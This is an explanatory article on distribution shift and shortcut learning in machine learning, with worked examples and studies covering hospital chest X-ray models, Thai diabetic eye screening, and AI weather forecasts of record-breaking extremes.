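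In this situation, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between a case and its answer stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary training on the skewed data finds the best predictor for the new cases if the model can express the true rule. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of training cases, *n*, grows, and its size also depends on how informative those cases are about the new ones.

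The result changes if the model can't express the true rule. Suppose the right answer is *x*², but the model can only fit straight lines. If the training cases have *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is *x* − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At *x* = 3, it predicts about 2.8 when the answer is 9. A billion more examples between 0 and 1 would only help the model estimate the same line more precisely.

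The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts a training example more heavily if cases like it are common where the system will be used. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), earlier theory suggests that this correction is needed only when the model can't express the true rule. However, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that a few examples with very large weights can make the result unstable, and they propose averaging over weaker and stronger versions of the correction. Weighting can't help in the *x*² example, because there are no training cases near 3 to weight more heavily.

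Large neural networks can express an enormous range of rules, including many wrong ones that fit the training data as well as the right one does. Training may favor a wrong rule if the cue it relies on is easier to pick up.

### A ceiling on error in a new place

The best-known theory of this broader problem is in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It allows for the possibility that the relationship between cases and answers can change. Suppose a model learned from X-rays at one hospital (the source) and doctors at another (the target) want to use it. The theory gives an upper limit, or bound, on the model's error at the target hospital.

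Let *H* be the set of all the rules that this type of model could learn, and let *h* be the one it did learn. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, the bound is:

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

- εₜ(*h*) is the target error, the share of cases at the new hospital that the model gets wrong.
- εₛ(*h*) is the source error, the same share at the hospital where it was trained.
- *d* is the divergence between the two hospitals' cases. To find it, take any two rules in *H* and compare how often they disagree with each other at each hospital. The largest difference for any pair is ½*d*.
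- λ is the combined error of the best compromise. For each rule in *H*, add its error at the source to its error at the target. λ is the smallest total.

The divergence is the least intuitive of these. One rule might look for signs of pneumonia in the lungs, and another for a mark left by a particular scanner. If the first hospital used that scanner for almost all its pneumonia patients and few others, the rules would nearly always agree there, and the source data couldn't be used to tell which was better. At a hospital without the scanner, they would often disagree. The divergence measures how much more two rules could disagree at the second hospital than at the first.

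Let *h*\* be the best compromise rule. At the target, the model's error is at most the error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the model and *h*\* disagree. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher at the target than at the source. At the source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

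Suppose the source error is 5 percent, ½*d* is 4 points and λ is 3 points. The model's error at the new hospital is then at most 12 percent. If millions more X-rays from the first hospital cut the source error to 1 percent, that limit would fall to 8 percent. More X-rays from the first hospital could never lower the limit below 7 percent, because the other two terms would not change.

| Term | Would more examples from the source shrink it? | What else could |
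|---|---|---|
| Source error | Yes, down to the error of the best rule in *H* | A model that can express better rules |
| Divergence | No | Training cases more like those at the target |
| Combined error, λ | No | A model that can express better rules, more consistent labels, or more information about each case |

A more flexible model may contain a better compromise rule, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of rules that might disagree at the new hospital, which can raise *d*.

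In practice, nobody knows *d* exactly and has to estimate it from samples. The full bound therefore includes a fourth term:

4√((2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ))/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of cases from each hospital, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and *v* measures how flexible the model is (the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way). This term shrinks as *m* grows, and the cases don't need labels. But half of them must come from the new hospital, so collecting more at the old one isn't enough.

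A developer can roughly estimate the divergence by training a second model to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. If the second model does no better than guessing, the images are probably similar in the ways that matter to that type of model. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labeled cases from the target. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, a model may fail even when the divergence is zero. Two hospitals could have indistinguishable X-rays but define pneumonia differently, so no single rule would do well at both.

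The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a high value doesn't prove that the model will do badly. It is often too loose to give useful numbers. If *v* and *m* are both a million, the fourth term alone is more than 20, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments used far too little data for the bound to give meaningful values. The theory is more useful for showing which kinds of error extra source data doesn't reduce.

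### When extra data should be left out

Ben-David and colleagues also asked what to do with a few labeled examples from the target and many from elsewhere. In a case based on their experiments with Amazon reviews, by their theory, it is best to ignore the outside data once there are about 3,130 target examples, even if the supply of outside data is infinite, because the mismatch then causes more error than the extra examples can remove. With fewer target examples, a large enough outside collection is worth using.

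Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in American intensive care units. They trained a simple statistical model on one hospital's records to predict which patients would die, and it had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. These differences are small, and since each test set had only 400 patients, most of whom survived, they may be partly due to chance.

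The type of model mattered too. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals. Shen and colleagues note that this fits the common belief that deep learning benefits more from additional data than simpler methods do.

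## How does a model come to rely on the wrong cue?

Adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data can also give a model a misleading cue. If one hospital has far more pneumonia patients than the other, anything in an image that reveals which hospital it came from also helps predict pneumonia.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The word also refers to the cue behind such a rule. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell the shapes apart by their location instead of their appearance, so it did well on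 new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when location no longer revealed the shape.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: the shape, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule, and a test set with the same layout can't show which one the network learned. People assume the network uses shape because they would use it themselves. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in color, which rats see poorly.

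A model can lower its training error by using any cue that correlates with the label in the training data. Such a cue becomes a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the real sign. The model will then pass any test in which the cue still correlates with the label.

### An example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals supply 10,000 chest X-rays each. Thirty percent of the first hospital's X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the second's. A model learns only to recognize the hospital, so it gives every X-ray from the first a 0.30 probability of pneumonia and every X-ray from the second a probability of 0.01.

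Training favors recognizing the hospital because doing so lowers the model's average loss. If the model gave every patient the overall pneumonia rate of 15.5 percent, that loss would be about 0.43. Recognizing the hospital cuts it to 0.33, a drop of nearly a quarter, even if the model has learned nothing about lungs.

To find the AUC, we pair each of the 3,100 sick patients with each of the 16,900 healthy ones:

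| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Second hospital | 29.70 million | Sick patient |
| First hospital | First hospital | 21.00 million | Tie |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 0.99 million | Tie |
| Second hospital | First hospital | 0.70 million | Healthy patient |

A tie counts as half a correct answer, so the pooled AUC is (29.70 + ½ × 21.99) / 52.39, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the model is useless to a doctor there, even though it looks moderately good on the combined test set.

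If each hospital supplied a hundred times more X-rays, every pair count in the table would be 10,000 times larger. The ratios between the counts would stay the same, and so would both AUCs.

### Why training picks up the easy cue first

A real model could learn to recognize both the hospital and the signs of pneumonia. Recent theory helps explain why models tend to learn the easy cue first, and why this can then interfere with learning the real one.

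In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network trained on an artificial task. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual procedure of correcting a network's weights a little at a time. Each example in the task is a long list of entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in, say, 90 percent of examples. The remaining entries are noise.

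Each of the first two entries matches the label only half the time, so neither helps until the network combines them. At the start of training, increasing the weight on the first entry therefore barely changes the average loss. Increasing the weight on the third entry lowers the loss right away, so this weight grows first. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that it grows exponentially fast.

The shortcut then slows learning of the true rule. Under the usual loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. If the shortcut has already cut that probability from 50 percent to 1 percent, the example changes the weights only one-fiftieth as much. Examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer still change the weights a lot, but there are few of them.

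If the exceptions are rare enough, the trained network gets almost all the ordinary examples right and almost all the exceptions wrong. This happens even when the network has enough data that it could have learned the true rule if there were no shortcut. But the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the lists get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule too, although it keeps the shortcut. So more data may help if it keeps including exceptions.

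Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical tool for tracking how a network's outputs change during training. In their simplified setting, the error that remains for each pattern after training time *t* is proportional to:

e^(−*rt*)

The learning rate *r* is higher for patterns that large groups of training examples share. Suppose it is ten times higher for a shortcut than for the real sign. When the error for the shortcut has fallen to 1 percent of its starting value, 63 percent of the error for the real sign remains.

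Lim and colleagues also found that the shortcut kept more influence on the output after training. They tested their ideas on image collections with known shortcuts, including one in which 95 percent of waterbirds appear against water. The shortcuts predicted the labels less reliably than the real features did, but the network learned them more easily, so a cue can dominate a model without being the best predictor in the data.

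Which cues are easy to learn also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used location to tell the stars from the moons.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The two-hospital example closely resembles one of the first tests of whether X-ray models work at new hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent at a network in Indiana.

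A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals, because the AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. That is higher than the 0.78 in the example mainly because the NIH, where pneumonia was rare, supplied most of the healthy X-rays.

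To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built several training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two places. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
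| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance, so that the NIH had more cases, produced the same pattern. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, which could have come from differences in patients or labels. The exact size of the effect in Indiana is uncertain, though, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

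Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have hidden the source, because the network could identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone.

Training a separate model for each hospital may not solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

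Pooling data from the two hospitals may still have been worthwhile. In Indiana, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the model trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai data, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The shortcut's clearest effect here was to make the pooled model look better than it was.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

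Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. This is like the two-hospital example with disease rates of 100 and 0 percent. A model that recognized only the source would have a perfect AUC of 1.0.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a model in the same way. They used 112,120 X-rays from the NIH as negative examples and 408 images from scientific publications and websites as positive ones. The model did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain. They then trained a model on the Spanish X-rays, whose positive and negative images came from the same region, and its performance dropped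 by a similar amount on images from the original sources.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also tested the suspected cues directly by swapping the left-or-right markers between positive and negative X-rays. Adding a marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

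Some of the performance that the model kept on the data from Spain was also suspect. The model could use a patient's position in front of the machine as a cue, and the difference in positioning was present in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2021, concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of the disease.

### Cues that work at every hospital

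Some misleading cues come from ordinary medical practice. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax therefore show a drain, but the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on the NIH collection to detect pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then recorded which of the pneumothorax patients in the test set had drains. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80 percent of the cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients doctors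 had already treated.

Part of this gap may exist because small pneumothoraces are harder to see and doctors often leave them to heal without a drain. But later work also suggests that drains affect how models perform. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. The difference was statistically significant with the natural mix of images with and without drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data by whether a drain was present.

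A model can also rely on cues too diffuse for anyone to name. Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health trained models on knee X-rays to predict things a knee can't plausibly show. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the models predicted whether patients avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73 and whether they avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63.

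These scores are well above guessing, but they don't mean that drinking beer visibly changes the knee. The X-rays came from several clinical centers, and *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could identify the center with more than 95 percent accuracy. If people's diets differ between centers, recognizing the center helps the model predict what they eat and drink. A knee X-ray may also reveal something about age, sex or weight. Healthcare in Europe reports that removing such cues helped only marginally.

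Predicting beer drinking is a useful test because nobody would believe that X-rays can reveal it. If the same X-rays had predicted a disease with an AUC of 0.73, the researchers might have thought they had found an early sign of the disease.

### When a second hospital makes things worse

The most thorough study of combining data from different hospitals is *When More is Less*, by Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They used four public collections of between 100,000 and 243,000 chest X-rays each. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one model on a single hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's. There are 12 ways to add one of the four hospitals' data to another's, which makes 108 settings across the nine labels.

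They tested both models on new X-rays from both hospitals and measured accuracy separately for the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy among these four groups. It will be low if a model misses most of the sick patients at one hospital, even if its average accuracy is high.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43 percent, even though the extra data came from one of the hospitals on which the researchers tested the model. When they kept the total number of X-rays the same, so that the second hospital added only variety, accuracy fell in 51 percent of settings.

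The explanation is the same as in the two-hospital example. A patient's hospital doesn't help predict who is sick when all the data come from one hospital, but it does when the data combine two hospitals with different disease rates. If the model uses this cue, its predictions should improve for sick patients at the hospital where the disease is common and for healthy patients at the hospital where it is rare, and get worse for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings.

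A fixed threshold for calling someone sick may also explain some of the losses. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers the model's probabilities overall, which could push more sick patients below the threshold even without a shortcut. In most of the settings, adding a hospital with a lower disease rate did more harm, which fits both explanations. But lower probabilities overall don't so easily explain why the gains and losses followed the hospital cue.

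Additional data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, but rarely helped with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest this may be because an enlarged heart is easier to recognize, so a model has less to gain from using the hospital cue.

### When balancing the data helps

One remedy is to make the hospitals' disease rates equal. Compton and colleagues did this by removing healthy X-rays from the hospital where the disease was rarer. In the two-hospital example, the second hospital has only 100 sick patients, so raising its pneumonia rate to 30 percent means keeping about 233 of its healthy X-rays and discarding the other 9,667. A model that recognized only the hospital would then have a pooled AUC of 0.5, but almost all of the second hospital's data would be gone.

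In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing the combined data improved it 45 times. But only 33 of those balanced models did better than the model trained on one hospital. In the 61 settings where the added data had helped, balancing reduced performance 26 times, probably because it discarded useful data.

Balancing helped most when the rate of a given disease differed widely between the two hospitals. Training on balanced data from two hospitals gave worse results than training on data from one in 27 percent of settings when balancing reduced the amount of data, but in only 16 percent when the amount stayed the same. A developer is therefore better off balancing the data by collecting more X-rays of sick patients at the second hospital than by discarding X-rays of healthy ones.

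Balancing can fail even when there is plenty of data. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces a slight haze that looks like an infection. If the model can't reliably tell which scanner produced an image, it can't separate the two causes of haze. How strongly haze indicates infection then depends on the mix of patients and scanners in the training data, and that mix may be different elsewhere. Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Their atelectasis model also carried the least information about the hospital, which fits the theory.

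### Traces of the camera

The hospital cue is hard to remove because it is almost everywhere in the image. Compton and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the four hospitals using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the center of each X-ray. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Models trained only to detect disease also carried enough information to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals whose X-rays were not in the training data.

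In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found similar traces in ordinary photographs, such as those left by the type of camera or by JPEG compression, which shrinks image files. These traces are hardly visible to people, but they can correlate with what is in the picture. In one huge collection of captioned images, for instance, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

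To test whether models exploit such links, the researchers took ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and gave each category of object its own compression setting. They varied how many images in each category received that setting. As the link became stronger, the trained networks recognized objects better in test images with the same link, but worse in the original test images. The networks also became more sensitive to traces the researchers hadn't manipulated, including those left by different makes of camera.

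A larger collection didn't prevent this. Models trained on the bigger version of ImageNet were more sensitive to these traces than models trained on the standard version, and the link between compression and content was slightly stronger in the bigger version. Randomly blurring images, changing their colors and turning some gray during training did help, but radiologists would need to check that this didn't also remove signs of disease.

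Foundation models for medicine could have the same weakness, though Stojnić and colleagues didn't test medical scans. *SHORTKIT-ML*, an April 2026 paper that introduced tools for detecting shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in such a model can carry over to many of the tasks developers later use it for.

### How researchers look for shortcuts

External validation exposed the problem in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, but it can't expose a cue that works at both the old and the new hospital, such as a chest drain. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital also doesn't prove that a shortcut caused it, since models can fail on unfamiliar cases for other reasons.

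Researchers can also compare the model's accuracy across groups of patients, but only if someone has recorded what distinguishes the groups. Hospital databases usually include age and sex, but the NIH collection didn't say who had a chest drain. The radiologist found that cue by going through the model's errors, and a less observant reviewer might have missed it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate this step with a program that grouped cases by similarity in the model's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, 17 percent of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84 percent in the low-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, however, the same method failed to separate the important groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a more basic problem. Because training encourages networks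 to ignore irrelevant variation between images, their internal features may not preserve the differences that such a search needs.

Researchers can also hide the part of the image that ought to matter. If a model still does better than guessing, it must be using something else. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a network given only the text labels printed on X-rays, which still detected abnormalities with an AUC of 0.638. Covering the labels in the full images raised the AUC slightly, from 0.844 to 0.857.

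This test misses cues that lie in the same place as the disease. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays by masking parts of them, but none in photographs of the eye used to detect glaucoma. Heatmaps have the same limitation. They color the regions that most affect a model's output, so they can show that a model uses the right part of the eye but not whether it uses the right feature there.

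Changing one cue at a time gives more direct evidence, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. *RoentMod* (2026) extends this idea with a model that makes realistic changes to chest X-rays. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searches the data instead, using networks that each look for one type of cue. Sharpness and contrast could predict the label in one public COVID-19 collection but not in three that medical professionals had assembled. All these methods depend on someone suspecting the right cue, so finding no problem with one cue doesn't rule out problems with others.

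Many developers don't look at all. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers from 2010 to 2024, concludes that most studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals.)

Even after finding a shortcut, developers may have too few cases that contradict it to tell whether the model still relies on it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of correcting models when data is scarce and the shortcut is strong. Adding altered versions of the training images worked most consistently, but the researchers had trouble choosing between versions of a model because so few of the held-back cases contradicted the shortcut. In the two-hospital example,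 setting aside a tenth of the X-rays would leave about 10 pneumonia patients from the second hospital, so each missed case would lower the measured sensitivity there by about 10 percentage points.

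## What happens when a case is unlike the training data?

A model can misjudge an unfamiliar case even if it never learned a shortcut. Distribution shift takes several forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Changes in the images, the patients and the disease

Sometimes only the inputs change. A model that learned to find diabetic eye disease in clear photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, may later receive dark or blurred ones. A small bleed still means the same thing, but the model wasn't trained to find one in a dark image. Adding dark photographs to the training data would probably help.

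A disease can also be more common in one place than another. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Only 30 percent of its alarms are right at a family practice where 5 percent of patients have the disease, compared with 77 percent at a specialist clinic where 30 percent of patients have it.

Developers can correct a model's probabilities for this if they know the new disease rate. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't, and the correction is:

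new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new place ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose a model trained at the specialist clinic gives a patient a 60 percent chance of disease, or odds of 1.5. The overall odds of disease are 0.43 at the clinic and 0.053 at the family practice. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.053/0.43 corrects the estimate for the same patient at the family practice, giving odds of about 0.18, or a probability of 16 percent. This correction needs no new training, but it is right only if sick patients look the same in both places and healthy patients do too.

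A change in the relation between signs and disease is harder to correct for. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, loss of smell was a strong sign of infection, so a model trained on patients from 2020 would have weighted it heavily. When the Omicron variant spread, far fewer infected people lost their sense of smell, and the model would have wrongly classified many of those who kept it as uninfected. More records from 2020 would only have reinforced the old rule, so the developers would have needed labeled cases of the new variant.

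### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Google developed a system that looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina. An early test used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program, all of them clear enough to judge, but clinics also have to deal with images that aren't.

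In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Before it arrived, nurses photographed and assessed patients' eyes, then sent the images to an eye doctor for review. Nurses varied in how well they could assess the images, so the clinics needed help.

A good photograph of the retina usually requires a dark room, so that the pupil opens wide, and most of the clinics didn't have a suitable one. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade and recommended that those patients see a specialist, which could mean a long trip for someone whose eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

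This did not measure diagnostic accuracy, and the system may have judged the clear images as well as it had in the laboratory. Rejecting an image it might misjudge is also safer than guessing. But patients with rejected images got no diagnosis from the system, and a test on gradable images couldn't have predicted how many such patients there would be.

A larger study of the Thai program had better results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) analyzed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. As a precaution, regional retina specialists checked every image. Screening led to referrals for 32 percent of the patients, because of eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image.

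This study suggests that the system could judge most patients well despite the problems with lighting and workflow. It came out after Beede and colleagues' paper, but its screening period ended before that paper appeared, so it isn't evidence that the clinics had fixed those problems.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting provides a more precise test, because a weather record marks the most extreme conditions previously observed at a place. AI weather models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a physics-based model. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeating this step produces a forecast for several days. Physics-based models instead calculate each step from equations for how the atmosphere behaves.

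Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather center ECMWF. For each small area of land and each month, they found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then tested the models on cases from 2020 that went beyond these values, including 162,751 heat records. (A single heatwave can break records in many neighboring areas and at several times.)

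Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behaved "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

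Part of this pull toward the past comes from how the models learn. Models like these typically learn by minimizing the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose the record for some town is 40°C, and the current weather could lead to 37°C with a probability of 80 percent or 42°C with a probability of 20 percent. The average squared error of a forecast *f* is:

0.8 × (*f* − 37)² + 0.2 × (*f* − 42)²

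The average squared error is lowest at *f* = 38, the probability-weighted average of the possible temperatures, where it equals 4. For a forecast of 42, it would be 20. The best forecast by this measure therefore never predicts a record, even though the temperature will break the record a fifth of the time, and the forecast will be 4 degrees too low each time it does.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) consider the comparison with HRES unfair because HRES simulates one possible future, while the AI models estimate the average of many.

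Averaging can explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. If HRES picked one of the two futures at random with the right probabilities, it would still predict 37°C on four-fifths of the days that reached 42°C, so its forecasts for those days would be 4 degrees too low on average. To do better, it must have had better information about which future was coming, tended to predict temperatures that were too high, or benefited from the data used to check the forecasts.

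The choice of reference data matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5 and checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, which is standard practice, though they also ran a comparison with a common reference. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. For temperature records two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES beat them when measured against the ECMWF analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

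### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same time. In the example above, a good ensemble of 50 forecasts would include about ten at 42°C, so a forecaster would see a 20 percent chance of a record. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022.

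The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced that share to 9 to 16 percent for the physics-based ensemble, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

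Again, the results depended on which data the forecasts were compared with. The two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only about 317,000 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both AI models on the Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models did better by 7 to 19 percent, depending on the model and the time of day.

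Older AI models may also contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts suggest. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to convert single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi and HRES into probabilities. The converted forecasts from GraphCast and Fuxi were usually the most informative, even about record-breaking events. The researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they tested it on, so the results show the models' potential rather than what a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

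There is less evidence about events far beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles at and beyond past records, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each area's yearly extremes. For heat forecast two days ahead, the AI models' advantage on a score combining probability and severity grew from 18–34 percent at the old record to 55–62 percent at two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases in the dataset were that extreme, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave.

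Much of the AI models' growing advantage came from days when nothing extreme happened, because the physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times too often and the AI models raised fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where the extreme heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 percent worse than the physics-based ones. Results for wind were mixed.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but it tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds.

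### Removing the strongest storms

None of these comparisons changes a model's training data, so they can't isolate the effect of missing examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) isolated it by training versions of one AI model, FourCastNet, on different parts of the same data. One version was trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed the quarter of samples that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5. For a third, they removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones.

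The test covered 20 storms in Category 5, the strongest class. The model trained with a random quarter of the data missing did about as well as the one trained on everything, but the model trained without strong cyclones failed badly. Starting from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken, while the real storms kept intensifying. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as the other models', so a general accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

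Losing a quarter of the data therefore mattered only when that quarter contained the relevant storms. Storms from other regions could partly replace the missing ones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific, the model still predicted some intense storms there, presumably because it had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

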